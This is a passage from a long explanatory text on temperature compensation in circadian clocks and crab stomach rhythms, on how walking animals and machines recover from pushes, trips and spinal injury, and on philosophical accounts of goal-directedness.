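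The evidence on amplitude is limited. Experimenters compared five such mutants. Two had smaller oscillations and shorter periods, as Sasai's theory predicts, but the amplitudes of the other three were not measured well enough to test this prediction. The evidence against a rival explanation based on competition for KaiA is clearer, because that explanation requires highly phosphorylated KaiC to build up in the cold, which experiments did not show.

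Researchers are still proposing new explanations for temperature compensation. *Robust topological oscillators govern a tunable phase transition to synchronized circadian rhythms* (2026) cites a preprint from the same year that attributes the Kai clock's compensation to an underlying bistability (two stable states). In fruit flies, according to *Disordered But Rhythmic* (2025), most explanations involve phosphate sites that control how long the protein PER lasts, but modelling also suggests a role for its partner, TIM. A single mechanism may not explain every clock, since the clock genes of animals, fungi, plants and cyanobacteria evolved independently.

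### Why a temperature step still resets the clock

A daily cycle of warmth and cold can entrain many compensated clocks, even though temperature hardly affects their period. Hatakeyama and Kaneko (2015), in *Reciprocity Between Robustness of Period and Plasticity of Phase in Biological Clocks*, argue that the adjustment that protects the period also shifts the phase.

Their simplest model is a circular clock with twist:

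dR/dt = f₁R − R³

dΘ/dt = f₁ω + f₂R²

Here R is the amplitude, Θ is the angle and ω is a constant, while f₁ and f₂ depend on temperature. On the limit cycle R² = f₁, so the clock's speed is f₁(ω + f₂).

Suppose ω, f₁ and f₂ are all 1, the period is 24 hours, and warming raises f₂ to 1.2. If f₁ stays at 1, the speed rises by 10% and the period falls to 21.8 hours. To keep the period at 24 hours, f₁ has to fall to 0.91, which shrinks the loop by about 5%.

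Now let the warmth last just long enough for the amplitude to settle, and then end. The state is now inside the original loop, where it turns more slowly because R is smaller. By the time it has spiralled back out, the clock is 11 minutes late. Without compensation the loop would not have shrunk, and this delay would not occur. For small changes, the two effects add up to a constant:

a × (relative change in period) + (phase shift) = c

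The less a temperature change affects the period, the more it shifts the phase.

In this circular model the shift is the same at every phase, so the shift could not produce a stable lock. Hatakeyama and Kaneko therefore also simulated a Kai clock and a fruit-fly gene clock, whose shifts do vary. In both, the phase response grew as the period became steadier, and the Kai clock needed fewer cycles to lock to a daily temperature rhythm when it was better compensated. The Kai model relies on competition for KaiA, much like the explanation that Sasai doubts, but the fly model does not.

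Evidence from living organisms is limited. A mutant of the bread mould *Neurospora* with poor compensation also shifts less than normal after a brief temperature change, as the theory predicts, but nobody had measured how closely the two are related. The suprachiasmatic nucleus may be an exception to the theory. It is very well compensated, but *Beyond the light-driven pacemaker* notes that daily temperature cycles within the body's normal range entrain it much less readily than they entrain other tissues, partly because its cells synchronize one another.

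### How cold stops a clock

Compensation works only over a limited range. In 2017 Murayama and colleagues reported that the Kai clock loses its self-sustained rhythm at about 19 °C. According to *Cold-induced suspension and resetting of Ca2+ and transcriptional rhythms*, which cites their work, the phosphate cycle becomes a damped oscillation below that temperature. This fits a Hopf bifurcation, in which a limit cycle shrinks to a point that becomes a stable resting state.

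In the simple amplitude equation, dr/dt = μr − r³, the loop has a radius of √μ when μ is positive and disappears when μ reaches zero. Suppose that μ is proportional to the number of degrees above 19 °C. The amplitude at 20 °C is then about 30% of its value at 30 °C, and at 19 °C it is zero. A clock that fails this way weakens as it cools, but its period need not change much.

A clock below its critical temperature may still be useful as a damped clock. *Period Homeostasis Near Hopf Bifurcation* (2026) notes that daily temperature cycles can revive its rhythm through resonance, much as regular pushes keep a swing moving.

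In slices of mouse suprachiasmatic nucleus, the daily rhythms of calcium and clock-gene activity stop at about 15 °C. Rewarming resets the calcium rhythm, and its normal timing relative to gene activity returns later. A clock stopped this way can't measure how long the cold lasted.

In *Circadian rhythms remain temperature compensated during a Q neuron–induced hibernation-like state*, Hirano, Takahashi and colleagues (2026) tested milder cold in living mice. They activated a group of brain cells that puts mice into a hibernation-like state and cools the brain and body to about 25 °C. The mice became active again 17 to 50 hours after the treatment. A clock with a Q10 of 2 would lose about 14 hours a day at that temperature, but the mice's activity rhythms returned between about one hour early and two hours late.

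Cells in the suprachiasmatic nucleus kept firing in a daily rhythm during the cold state, with a smaller amplitude and no significant change in period. But Hirano and colleagues calculated the period from recordings that each covered only 48 hours, so they could have missed a small change. The shifts in timing also varied more than in untreated mice, which suggests that the cold made the clock less reliable.

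In tissue slices at the same temperature, by contrast, rhythms faded strongly or reset. The team suspects that signals from the rest of the body help keep the clock going, but it has not identified them. Slices don't always fail at this temperature, though. The work that found the stop at about 15 °C reported continued rhythms at 22 to 28 °C, so the method or the rhythm being measured may account for part of the difference.

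### A crab rhythm that speeds up

The pyloric circuit, which drives the filtering of food in a crab's stomach, also has to work over a wide range of temperatures. In shallow water in summer, a Jonah crab can experience temperatures from 8 to 24 °C in a single day.

In *Precise Temperature Compensation of Phase in a Rhythmic Motor Pattern* (2010), Tang, Goeritz and colleagues gradually warmed seven preparations from 7 to 23 °C. The rhythm sped up from 0.7 to 2.9 cycles per second, but each neuron kept firing at almost the same point in the cycle. They also measured some of the currents that help determine when the lateral pyloric (LP) neuron fires.

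| Feature | Q10 |
|---|---|
| Frequency of the rhythm | 2.32 |
| Phase at which the LP neuron starts firing | 1.00 |
| Phase at which the pyloric constrictor neurons start firing | 1.01 |
| Inhibitory current into the LP neuron | 2.29 |
| Conductance of I_A, a current that delays firing | 1.90 |
| Rate at which I_A shuts off | 3.78 |
| Conductance of I_h, a current that hastens firing | 3.13 |
| Rate at which I_h turns on | 3.36 |

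If all reactions in each system had the same Q10, a crab's circuit could keep its phases, but a circadian clock could not keep its period. For example, in the model of two neuron groups that take turns, the time between switches is proportional to the fatigue time constant T. If warming shortens T and changes nothing else, every part of the cycle shortens in proportion.

The measured Q10s differ, however, and their effects diverge further as the temperature change grows. Over 16 °C, a Q10 of 1.90 gives a 2.8-fold increase and a Q10 of 3.78 gives an 8.4-fold increase. Marder, Haddad and colleagues (2015) explain in *How can motor systems retain performance over a wide temperature range?* that the constant phases therefore depend on a balance between processes that change by different amounts.

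Tang and colleagues tested whether such a rhythm would withstand warming in 1,270 model neurons that fired in bursts at 23.5 °C but had different amounts of each ion channel. They gave every channel's opening and closing rates a Q10 of 2 and simulated temperatures down to 7 °C. Only 60.5% of the models burst at every temperature and sped up steadily with warming. Of those, 68.5% also kept their bursts at roughly the same fraction of the cycle, which is about 41% of the original set. Equal Q10s for channel opening and closing were not enough to preserve the rhythm in every model, because the neuron's other processes also have to speed up to match.

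The measured Q10s seem to help keep the LP neuron firing at the same point in the cycle. In models of the neuron alone, it tended to fire later in the cycle as the rhythm sped up, but this delay was smaller when Tang and colleagues gave I_A and I_h the Q10s they had measured in crabs.

### The same pattern from different currents

Alonso and Marder (2020), in *Temperature compensation in a small rhythmic circuit*, looked for complete pyloric circuits that could withstand warming. They started with 36 models that worked at 10 °C, each with its own set of 31 conductances, and searched for Q10 values that would preserve the rhythm up to 25 °C. They found several suitable sets of Q10 values for every model, although randomly chosen values would almost never work.

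The currents that produce the rhythm changed considerably with temperature, even though the circuit's output stayed nearly the same. A current that helped to end a burst at 10 °C could be unimportant at 25 °C, when another had taken over its role. Removing the same current could therefore have quite different effects at low and high temperatures.

In the preprint *Ih Block Reveals Separation of Timescales in Pyloric Rhythm Response*, Schapiro, Rittenberg and colleagues (2024) blocked the current I_h in crabs with caesium. The block lowered the Q10 of the frequency between 11 and 21 °C from about 1.75 to about 1.35. With I_h blocked, the LP neuron also began and ended its bursts earlier in the cycle as the temperature rose. Even without caesium, the end of its burst moved earlier by 7% of a cycle per 10 °C, so the phases are not perfectly constant.

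The block had a second effect that measurements at steady temperatures would have missed. The rhythm often slowed for a while as the temperature rose, then sped up once the temperature had settled. The frequency fell in 31% of the cycles during warming, compared with 7.5% without caesium.

Schapiro and colleagues then added a drug that blocks the follower neurons' feedback to the pacemaker. The normal increase in frequency with temperature returned, but the temporary slowing remained. I_h therefore seems to affect the final frequency through the followers' feedback and to smooth the transition within the pacemaker.

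### Failure and rescue in the heat

Above a certain temperature, the pyloric rhythm breaks down. In one preparation that Marder and colleagues describe, the pacemaker's PD neurons fell silent at 31 °C, the LP neuron almost stopped and the pyloric constrictor neurons fired continuously. The normal rhythm returned after cooling to 11 °C. Preparations that behave alike at moderate temperatures break down in different ways, probably because their channels differ. Alonso and Marder's models also behaved alike at moderate temperatures and broke down in different ways.

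The limit also depends on the animal's history. In the winter of 2011–2012, the laboratory's crabs came from water 6 to 8 °C warmer than usual. Preparations from four of those crabs kept their rhythm until 36 or 37 °C, higher than Marder and colleagues had seen before, and one reached almost 7 cycles per second. In the next two years the limit was lower again. Four animals from one unusual winter are a small sample, but preparations from crabs that had spent three to four weeks in warm tanks also tolerated more heat.

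The gastric mill rhythm, which drives the crab's chewing, is much more fragile in isolation. It comes from two neurons that inhibit each other, and it needs input from modulatory neurons in other ganglia. Städele, Heigele and Stein (2015), in *Neuromodulation to the Rescue*, warmed only the ganglion that contains this circuit. An increase from 10 to 13 °C stopped the regular gastric mill rhythm, while the pyloric rhythm in the same ganglion continued.

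The team traced the failure to current leaking through the membrane of one of the two neurons, the lateral gastric neuron. Warming increased this leak, so the signals the neuron received had less effect on its voltage. When the team used a computer-controlled electrode to cancel the extra leak, the rhythm came back at 13 °C. Adding an artificial leak stopped the rhythm at 10 °C. These tests are strong evidence that the increased leak causes the failure.

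Stimulating a modulatory neuron more strongly also rescued the rhythm. This neuron releases a peptide that turns on an inward current in the lateral gastric neuron, and this current counteracts the leak. Bursting stopped at 12.7 °C on average with the weakest stimulation that could start the rhythm, and at 15.9 °C with 75% more stimulation.

In a living crab, the modulatory neurons warm up along with the circuit. Städele and Stein (2022), in *Neuromodulation Enables Temperature Robustness and Coupling Between Fast and Slow Oscillator Circuits*, reproduced this by controlling the temperature of the ganglia separately. The gastric mill (chewing) rhythm failed when they heated only its own ganglion, but returned when they heated the other ganglia to the same temperature. Heating also made the modulatory neuron more active. The circuit's resistance to heat therefore depends on neurons outside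 it, much as the mouse's clock seems to need the rest of the body in the cold.

### Period or phase

A circadian clock needs a constant period because it has to match the 24-hour day in every season. The stomach rhythm that filters food does not have to match any outside cycle, but the muscles must contract in the right order. It makes sense, then, that warming barely changes the property each rhythm needs for its function, which is the period for the clock and the phases for the stomach rhythm.

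The crab may not benefit from every increase in speed. According to Marder and colleagues, the stomach muscles follow the nerve signals better below 2 cycles per second. Warming speeds up the rhythm less in intact crabs than in dissected preparations, possibly because of sensory feedback. The effect is smaller still in crabs that have lived in warm water.

A perfectly constant period may not be best for every clock. Some wild *Arabidopsis* and barley plants have clocks that speed up in the heat. *Early birds and night owls*, a review of variation among plants, links this to better growth at high temperatures. Such clocks are less common in cultivated barley. These are correlations, and the genes that alter the clock may improve growth in some other way.

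## Recovery of gait after a push, a trip or an injury

A push or a trip can throw a walker off balance within a few hundredths of a second, whereas a change in temperature usually affects a rhythm gradually. The walker has to recover before it hits the ground. The body's mechanics respond first, then its reflexes, and then the timing of the steps may shift. Over minutes or weeks, an animal can also settle into a different gait.

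### The return map

The state of a walking body includes the angle and speed of every joint, which makes its limit cycle hard to picture. It is easier to record the state once per stride, for example each time the right foot lands. The return map is the rule that gives the state at each landing from the state at the previous one. In a steady gait the body is in the same state at every landing, so the cycle reduces to a fixed point, a single point that the map leaves unchanged.

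McGeer (1990), in *Passive Dynamic Walking*, began with a wagon wheel without its rim, which is about the simplest object that takes steps. It rolls downhill from one spoke to the next, losing energy whenever a spoke hits the ground and gaining energy from the slope in between. Let E be the wheel's energy of motion just after a landing, in units that make the steady value 1. If the slope adds two-thirds of a unit before the next landing, and the wheel keeps 60% of its energy when it lands, then

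next E = 0.6 × (E + 2/3) = 0.6E + 0.4

When E is 1, the next value is also 1. If a push removes half the energy, E is 0.5 right after the push and then 0.70, 0.82, 0.89, 0.94 and 0.96 at the next five landings. Each step leaves 60% of the error (the difference between E and 1), so less than 8% remains after five steps (0.6⁵ = 0.078). The same arithmetic applies to an animal if 60% of an error remains after each stride. If the factor were negative instead of 0.6, the error would change sign at each step, and if it were larger than 1 or smaller than −1, the error would grow.

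The factor of 0.6 measures how quickly small errors shrink, not how hard a push the wheel can recover from. After each landing the wheel needs enough energy to climb over its new spoke, or it rocks back and comes to rest. If the climb takes 0.3 units, the wheel recovers only from pushes that leave E above 0.3. On a gentler slope the same wheel still keeps 60% of its energy at each landing, so small errors shrink just as fast. But a weaker push can stop it, because it rolls more slowly and the climb takes a larger share of its energy.

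The return map also leaves out timing. Like a free-running clock, the wheel stays behind schedule after its slow steps.

### Mechanics alone

McGeer then built a machine with stiff legs, a hinge at the hip and curved feet. Gravity powered its walk down a shallow ramp, and its only control came from small motors that lifted the swinging foot clear of the ground. When someone started it by hand, it settled into a steady gait after a few steps.

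The machine's state at the start of a step consists of the leg angle and the speed of each leg, so its return map has three factors, one for each independent way the state can deviate from its steady gait. McGeer calculated these factors for a slope of 2.5%.

| Type of error | Factor per step | Error left after 5 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Walking speed wrong for the slope | 0.70 | 17% |
| Swinging leg moving at the wrong speed | −0.05 | almost none |
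| Step length wrong for the walking speed | −0.83 | 39% |

The last error is the slowest to disappear. The machine totters, taking steps that are alternately too long and too short.

These factors apply only to small errors. The machine would fall over if someone stood it upright and let go. In McGeer's calculations, the swinging leg could start at any speed from below zero to more than 150% of normal, but many walkers could tolerate an error of only a few per cent in the speed of the standing leg. A machine that started barely inside the basin of attraction still recovered almost as the small-error factors predicted, so recovery would not slow enough near the edge to serve as a warning.

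McGeer also calculated the effect of a horizontal shove at the hip in mid-step. A typical walker could withstand about a quarter of the shove that would topple the same machine standing still with its legs locked. Beyond that, the shoves it could withstand alternated in bands with those that knocked it over, so a walker that fell after one shove might have stayed up after a slightly harder one. Walkers with larger feet were harder to knock over, even though they took longer to stop tottering after small errors.

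Later machines walked with even less help. Collins, Wisse and Ruina (2001) built one 85 centimetres tall, with knees and arms, that walked down a 3.1-degree slope at about half a metre per second. *An Uncontrolled Toy That Can Walk But Cannot Stand Still* (Coleman and Ruina, 1997) describes a two-legged toy that walks stably but falls over from every standing position. The simulations that inspired its design did not predict that it would walk stably, so such calculations can also miss a stable gait.

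Muscles and joints also resist sudden movement, partly like springs and partly like a car's shock absorbers. In 2002, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, tested how much this helps the cockroach *Blaberus discoidalis*, which runs on two alternating sets of three legs. They mounted a tiny cannon on the insect's back that fired a steel ball to one side. The recoil pushed the running cockroach the other way for less than 10 milliseconds, giving it sideways momentum equal to about 80% of its forward momentum.

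The cockroaches' sideways speed began to fall 13 milliseconds after the start of the push, on average, and was back within its normal range after 27 milliseconds. They did not need to take a new step to recover, and the timing of their steps did not change detectably. Thirteen milliseconds is about as fast as the quickest reflexes known in cockroaches, so the experiment can't rule out a contribution from reflexes, but the legs' own springiness probably started the recovery. Only 11 of the 237 trials were usable.

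In *The role of the mechanical system in control*, Kubow (1999) simulated a running cockroach with no equivalent of neural feedback. The model ran stably and recovered from a sideways push, but it needed several strides to do so, whereas real cockroaches recovered within a single step. Resistance inside the muscles and joints could account for much of the difference.

Georgia Tech's *How roaches run on rough terrian* (2015) describes a harder test, in which cockroaches ran over obstacles up to three times their hip height. The researchers detected no change in the activity of important control muscles or in the precise coordination of the legs. On even larger obstacles, the cockroaches did change the signals to their muscles. Some adjustments on the smaller obstacles may have been too slight to detect, but the results suggest that the body's mechanics can handle a lot of disturbance before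 the nervous system has to adjust.

### Reflexes that depend on phase

When something touches the top of a cat's paw, a reflex lifts the paw over the obstacle, but only if the leg is swinging. Mechanics alone would not lift it. Hans Forssberg described this reflex, called the stumbling corrective reaction, in 1979.

*A sensory signal related to left-right symmetry* describes experiments in intact cats that imitated the touch by electrically stimulating the nerves from the top of the paw. During the swing, the fast response activated muscles that bend the knee and ankle in the hind legs and the elbow in the forelegs. While the leg was on the ground, it instead reduced the activity of muscles that straighten the leg, which may lower the body and keep the foot down for longer. Slower responses often followed, and these help correct the leg's path and start the next part of the step.

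The cats also walked on a split-belt treadmill, which has a separate belt for the legs on each side. The fast responses still depended on phase in the usual way when one belt ran faster than the other, so this dependence doesn't require a symmetrical gait.

The other legs have to adjust as well. In *Sensory Perturbations from Hindlimb Cutaneous Afferents Generate Coordinated Functional Responses*, stimulating one hind leg just as it was about to leave the ground made the opposite hind leg stay down longer. Stimulation in mid-swing prolonged the activity of muscles that straighten the opposite leg, but did not keep that leg down longer. The opposite leg thus gives more support while the disturbed one completes its movement. Neither stimulus changed how long the opposite hind leg spent in the air.

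A trip can also delay or advance the rhythm of walking depending on when it happens, as light can with the body clock. People who trip early in the swing usually lift the foot higher and land it later. Those who trip late in the swing usually lower the foot at once, so it lands sooner.

### Changes in the timing of steps

A reflex may change only the step in which it occurs. If the later steps also come early or late, the disturbance has reset the rhythm.

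Revzen, Burden and colleagues (2013), in *Instantaneous kinematic phase reflects neuromechanical response to lateral perturbations of running cockroaches*, looked for a phase shift in cockroaches that ran onto a cart, which then jerked sideways. The jerk changed the insects' speed relative to the cart by about 0.5 metres per second, nearly twice their running speed. The team calculated phase continuously from film of the legs, without waiting for the next footfall, and compared it with the phase the legs would have reached undisturbed. The legs kept their original timing for about a tenth of a second and then slowed down. This delay suggests that the body's mechanics produced the first part of the recovery and that the nervous system then altered the rhythm.

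How well the cockroaches recovered their direction depended on which legs were on the ground. Revzen and colleagues found that animals with a front and a hind leg resisting the pull recovered their heading within 300 milliseconds, while those with only a middle leg on that side did not. In the cannon experiment, the set of legs on the ground had made no clear difference. But the cannon's push was weaker, and with only five or six trials for each set of legs, the Berkeley team could easily have missed an effect.

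A disturbed leg also has to get back into step with the others. Couzin-Fuchs, Kiemel and colleagues (2015), in *Intersegmental coupling and recovery from perturbations in freely running cockroaches*, used magnetic pulses to disturb one leg at a time and recorded all six. They modelled the legs as six oscillators that influence one another's phase, and the version that best fitted the recordings connected only neighbouring legs. In this model, the undisturbed legs provide an outside timing signal, which a single oscillator lacks. This signal can restore the order of the steps, although the whole animal may still step earlier or later than it would have without the disturbance.

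Funato and colleagues tested every phase of the stride in people walking on a treadmill. The subjects were 11 healthy men, most of whom did only one of the experiment's two versions. In the main version, five men walked at 1 metre per second while the belt, at random intervals of up to half a second, either sped up to about 2.2 metres per second or stopped. The belt took a tenth of a second to change speed and another tenth to return. The men did 15 three-minute sessions with each type of disturbance.

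The disturbances came too often for the team to measure each one's effect separately, so they multiplied the pattern of belt speeds in each stride by the resulting change in the stride's timing, and averaged the products over about 2,000 strides per man. In this average, disturbances cancel out at phases where they don't affect the rhythm and remain at phases where they consistently advance or delay it.

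The curve peaked near the moment a foot left the ground and reached a trough 40 to 70 milliseconds before a foot landed. Speeding up the belt advanced the rhythm near lift-off and delayed it just before landing, while slowing the belt had the opposite effects. Eight men also did a version with single disturbances about five seconds apart. Slowing the belt gave a similar curve there, but the results for speeding it up were too scattered to show a clear pattern.

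The measurements don't show where in the body the shift arises. A treadmill moves the legs directly, so a disturbance could shift the timing of steps even in a walking machine with no nervous system. In simulations that Funato and colleagues cite, however, resetting the rhythm when a foot lands makes a model walker more stable. Sensory signals that shift the rhythm may therefore make walking more stable, even if the nervous system could keep perfect time without them.

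### A new cycle instead of the old one

Apart from changes in timing, these responses all bring the walker back to the gait it had before. That is no longer the right response if the body or the ground has changed for good. The return map can describe both situations:

next x = F(x, p)

Here x is the state at the start of a stride, and p is everything that stays constant from stride to stride, such as the weight of the legs, the speed of the treadmill and the settings of the nervous system. A push changes x but not p, so the walker returns to the old fixed point. A change in p moves or removes the fixed point, and the walker has to settle into a different cycle if there is one.

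A changed body can settle into a new gait without any learning. When McGeer simulated a walking machine whose legs differed slightly in mass, its gait repeated every two steps, as a limp does, instead of every step. With a 10% difference in mass, it repeated every four steps. These limps are stable, so the machine would return to them after a small push. A little friction at the hip could eliminate the walking cycle, and shifting the mass of the legs backwards could restore it.

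Animals can also change their own part of p. When people walk on a split-belt treadmill with the belts at different speeds, their steps are uneven at first but become more even over several minutes. When the belts return to the same speed, they limp in the opposite direction for a while. If they had only been reacting to the belts, their normal gait would have returned at once. The limp shows that the nervous system had changed its commands and needed time to change them back.

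Steps of equal length don't necessarily use the least energy on a split-belt treadmill. Sánchez, Simha and colleagues reported in 2021 that people who walked on one for 45 minutes tended to go past equal step lengths and take longer steps onto the fast belt. This let the treadmill do some of the work and reduced the energy they used. People who look fully adapted after ten minutes may therefore still be moving toward a gait that uses less energy.

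Jessica Selinger and colleagues tested the role of energy more directly in 2015. People normally choose a step rate close to the one that uses the least energy. The team fitted walkers with robotic knee braces whose resistance depended on step rate, so that the rate using the least energy was now higher or lower than the one they preferred. The walkers moved to the new optimal rate within minutes, although this saved less than 5% of the energy. When the team briefly forced them away from it, they returned within seconds to the new rate rather than their original one.

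That last test is a good way to distinguish the two kinds of recovery. If the walkers had held the new step rate only by responding to what they felt at each step, they would have had to find it again gradually. They returned to it quickly, which suggests that their ordinary corrections now led to the new rate. However, many walkers did not start to adapt until the experimenters had guided them through other step rates. A stable gait can therefore persist even when another would use less energy, because a walker who always corrects small deviations gets little experience of the alternatives.

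Nidhi Seethapathi, Barrett Clark and Manoj Srinivasan published a model in 2024 that combines the two processes. A fast controller corrects each disturbance and keeps the simulated walker upright. A slower learning process makes small random changes to that controller and keeps those that reduce a combined score of energy use and a small penalty for uneven steps. The model reproduced results from two new experiments and ten earlier ones, including some with split-belt treadmills, weighted legs and exoskeletons.

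The model shows how a body can keep correcting errors and still move to a better cycle. The corrections keep the body from falling while the learner tries out changes too small to be dangerous. The model's success doesn't show that the nervous system measures energy as the model does. Seethapathi and colleagues say that other processes may also be at work, such as reducing the difference between what a walker expects to feel and what it feels.

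An external device can search for an energy-efficient gait on the walker's behalf. *Human-in-the-loop optimization of wearable device parameters using an EMG-based objective function* used muscle activity as a proxy for energy use, because measuring it directly requires cumbersome equipment. The algorithm adjusted walkers' step rate and found one that reduced their energy use. This could help people who are slow to find such a gait themselves or have trouble doing so, although the result concerns the algorithm's ability to find one, not the walkers'.

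### Stepping after a spinal injury

An injury can change the nervous system itself. If surgeons cut completely through a cat's spinal cord in the middle of the back, the brain can no longer control the hind legs. The central pattern generator for those legs lies below the cut, but at first the cat can't walk with them.

Hugues Barbeau and Serge Rossignol reported in 1987 that adult cats could regain hind-leg stepping with treadmill training after an injury that cut off the brain's input to the circuits that produce it. Rossignol and Bouyer (2004), in *Adaptive Mechanisms of Spinal Locomotion in Cats*, put the recovery time at several days or weeks. They also compared leg movements and muscle activity in the same cats before and after the injury and found a clear resemblance, so the hind legs had returned to something close to their old cycle without that input.

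*The recovery of standing and locomotion after spinal cord injury* tested whether training explains the recovery, since repeated stepping could strengthen the connections that stepping needs. One group of cats trained on a treadmill, one had their calf muscles rhythmically squeezed by hand, and one had no training. Standing and stepping recovered without training specific to either task. The proposed explanation is that the neurons below the injury become excitable again on their own, much as the crab's stomach circuit may regain some of its rhythm after losing its modulators.

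The weekly tests were a little like training, since each included about 30 seconds on a moving treadmill with and without stimulation of the skin under the tail, which encourages stepping. But the first three cats went without these tests and still recovered substantially. The training in earlier experiments may have improved the steps or sped up recovery, but it probably wasn't necessary for stepping.

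Earlier partial injuries can prepare the spinal cord to recover stepping sooner after a complete cut. *Spinal sensorimotor circuits play a prominent role in hindlimb locomotor recovery* examined three cats that had already recovered from two partial cuts, one on each side of the cord at different levels. Nine or ten weeks after the second cut, surgeons cut the cord completely. The hind legs could step the next day, whereas stepping normally takes at least three weeks to return. One cat dragged its legs on the second day unless the researchers stimulated its skin, but it stepped well without help after a week. The circuits below the injury had evidently changed while some connections to the brain remained. These changes did not restore posture or coordination between the front and hind legs.

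The cord can also preserve a limp. In other experiments, surgeons cut half of the cord in cats, which made their walking uneven, and cut it completely three weeks later. In five cats that had no training after the second operation, the unevenness lasted for the remaining three weeks of the experiment. The circuits had settled into a new cycle after the first injury, and they kept it even though the second had removed the difference between the two sides. A gait that compensates for one injury can thus become a handicap when circumstances change.

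### Where recovery fails

Gravity sets a time limit on every recovery. In the upside-down pendulum model, a small error in the body's lean grows in proportion to itself:

lean error ∝ e^(t/τ), with τ = √(l/g)

Here l is the height of the body's centre of mass and g is the acceleration due to gravity. For a height of 0.9 metres, τ is 0.3 seconds, so the error doubles about every 0.2 seconds until the next foot lands. If the swinging leg takes 0.4 seconds to land, the error has almost quadrupled by then. The new step can correct it only if the foot can reach far enough. Otherwise, the walker takes several steps, grabs a handhold or falls.

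Most experiments stay well inside this limit. Funato and colleagues stopped increasing the belt's changes in speed when the men felt likely to lose their balance. They also used their curves to calculate the effect of disturbances three times as strong as the single ones they had used. The predicted rhythm went backwards in some parts of the stride, which the team doubted that people could do. A phase response curve from gentle disturbances is a poor guide to a fall, as are the factors of a return map.

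A walker that leaves the basin of attraction of walking may come to rest upright instead of falling. A rimless wheel that fails to climb over a spoke comes to rest on two spokes. Cats can stop and stand, and a standing cat can resist a sideways force at the hip equal to the weight of half a kilogram or more. Coleman and Ruina's toy cannot stand stably, so it falls if it fails to walk.

An animal can also switch to a different gait. A walker's hip travels in an arc over the standing foot, and gravity can hold the body on that arc only up to a speed of √(gl), where g is gravitational acceleration and l is leg length. For a 0.9-metre leg, that is about 3 metres per second. People start to run at around 2 metres per second, well below the limit. On the Moon, where gravity is a sixth as strong, the limit falls to about 40% of its value on Earth. McGeer notes that the astronauts there hopped rather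 than walk so slowly.

Cockroaches change gait near the top of their speed range too. According to *Speed dependent phase shifts and gait changes in cockroaches*, they stop landing three legs together and stagger the footfalls. At those speeds the body bounces too little for the legs to store much energy as springs, and staggering the footfalls may save energy and make the insects harder to knock off course.

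## Are these rhythms goal-directed by their behaviour alone?

A walker who recovers from a shove and a clock that regains its normal swing after a light pulse both seem to be aiming at something. One argument for saying that they are relies only on how they behave:

1. A system is goal-directed if it converges on a small set of states from a wide range of starting states, and continues to do so when something disturbs it.
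2. Body clocks, central pattern generators and walking animals behave in this way.
3. Therefore, they are goal-directed.

The small set of states is called the target set. The argument is valid, so anyone who denies the conclusion has to reject a premise. The argument does not depend on how the system evolved, what it is for or whether it represents its goal.

### Why look only at behaviour?

In 1977 the philosopher Ernest Nagel defended a behavioural test for goal-directedness. Okasha (2022) recounts in *Goal Attributions in Biology* that Nagel rejected tying goals to intentions, because a tadpole turns into a frog without anything like a desire to become one. He also rejected the biologist Ernst Mayr's proposal to tie goals to a program, such as the instructions in DNA. Nagel argued that the knee-jerk reflex is programmed too but has no goal, and that people recognise goal-directed processes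 without seeing a program.

Okasha finds this last point unconvincing, because how we recognise something can differ from what makes it what it is. People could recognise water long before they knew its chemical formula. Similarly, behaviour could be good evidence that a system is goal-directed without being what makes it so.

Nagel followed Gerd Sommerhoff, who had proposed two signs of goal-directedness in 1950. A system shows plasticity if it can reach the same state by different routes or from different starting points. It shows persistence if it adjusts when something pushes it off course. Bedau's *Goal-directed systems and the good* illustrates both with the water content of mammals' blood, which stays near 90%. The kidneys remove water, the muscles release it, and both change their rates when the level rises or falls.

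In state-space terms, plasticity depends on the width of the basin of attraction. Persistence is almost the same property, since a push that leaves the system inside its basin only gives it a new starting state. The two differ when a disturbance changes the system's rules as well as its state. For example, a weight strapped to one leg can eliminate the old walking cycle, however wide its basin was.

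Heylighen, in *The Meaning and Origin of Goal-Directedness*, interprets a goal as a far-from-equilibrium attractor. An attractor is a state or set of states that a system moves towards from nearby states, and a stable limit cycle is one kind. "Far from equilibrium" means the system needs a continuous supply of energy to stay there. *Goal Directedness, Chemical Organizations, and Cybernetic Mechanisms* (2021) explicitly allows a goal to be a stable pattern in time instead of an end state, so a cycle can count as a goal.

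Researchers who study artificial agents have a similar concept, the optimizing system, although *Defining optimization* notes that they have no accepted formal definition of it. One proposal counts any system that tends to move from a broad basin towards a smaller target set and still does so after a disturbance. This is very close to requiring an attractor. A ball in a valley qualifies, and so does a tree, which grows towards its full size even after losing a branch, although the proposal does not count a tree as an agent. A satellite does not qualify, because it doesn't return to its old orbit after a nudge.

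The satellite and the frictionless pendulum both show that repetition is not enough to make a system goal-directed. Bedau lists the pendulum among the systems that pass the test of persistence and plasticity, but it shouldn't pass, because a push permanently widens its swing. It reliably keeps swinging at some width, but that is true of all its moving states, so they don't converge. A self-sustained clock does converge, and in the simplest model it reaches a single loop from every point of the plane except the centre.

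### The marble in the bowl

A marble released anywhere in a bowl comes to rest at the bottom, and returns there if someone flicks it. It passes the test too, though hardly anyone thinks it has a goal. Bedau calls this the equilibrium problem, because the same is true of many systems that settle into equilibrium.

Some people accept that a marble settling at the bottom of a bowl is goal-directed. *Defining optimization* accepts that attractors are optimizers, but treats agents as a more interesting kind of optimizer. Babcock and McShea (2023), in *Goal Directedness and the Field Concept*, hold that goal-directedness comes in degrees and that a ball in a bowl has very little of it. Nagel thought a term covering nearly every process would be useless.

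Bedau adds that if behaviour alone determined a system's goals, a broken system would count as aiming at whatever it now does. The cats that kept their limp after a second spinal operation would then have had limping as their goal.

Nagel tried to exclude the marble by also requiring that the variables governing a goal-directed system be independent, meaning that, within limits, any value of one can occur with any value of the others. His example was the Watt governor, a pair of weighted arms that spin with a steam engine and reduce the steam supply as they spread. When the governor is not connected to the engine, any engine speed can occur with any spread of the arms. The link between the two comes from how the machine is put together, not from a law of nature.

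Nagel did not make clear which variables he meant to be independent. He can't have meant just any two, because a marble's position and velocity are already independent. Bedau considers five readings and finds a problem with each.

| What the system must have | Problem |
|---|---|
| At least two independent variables | Admits a pendulum on a rubber band whose length changes with temperature |
| At least two independent restoring forces | Admits a steel pendulum with a magnet below it |
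| Independent restoring forces that are coordinated | Excludes the kidneys and muscles, which each respond separately to the blood |
| Restoring forces independent of the disturbing ones | Excludes most goal-directed systems, whose responses have to match the disturbance |
| Restoring forces that match the disturbance because of the system's own structure | Admits the marble, since shattering the bowl destroys the match |

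Nagel adopted the last reading in reply to a critic. He could answer the bowl objection by pointing out that the engine and governor both survive separation, whereas shattering the bowl destroys one of the parts. But the pendulum and magnet also survive separation, and putting them back together doesn't give them a goal.

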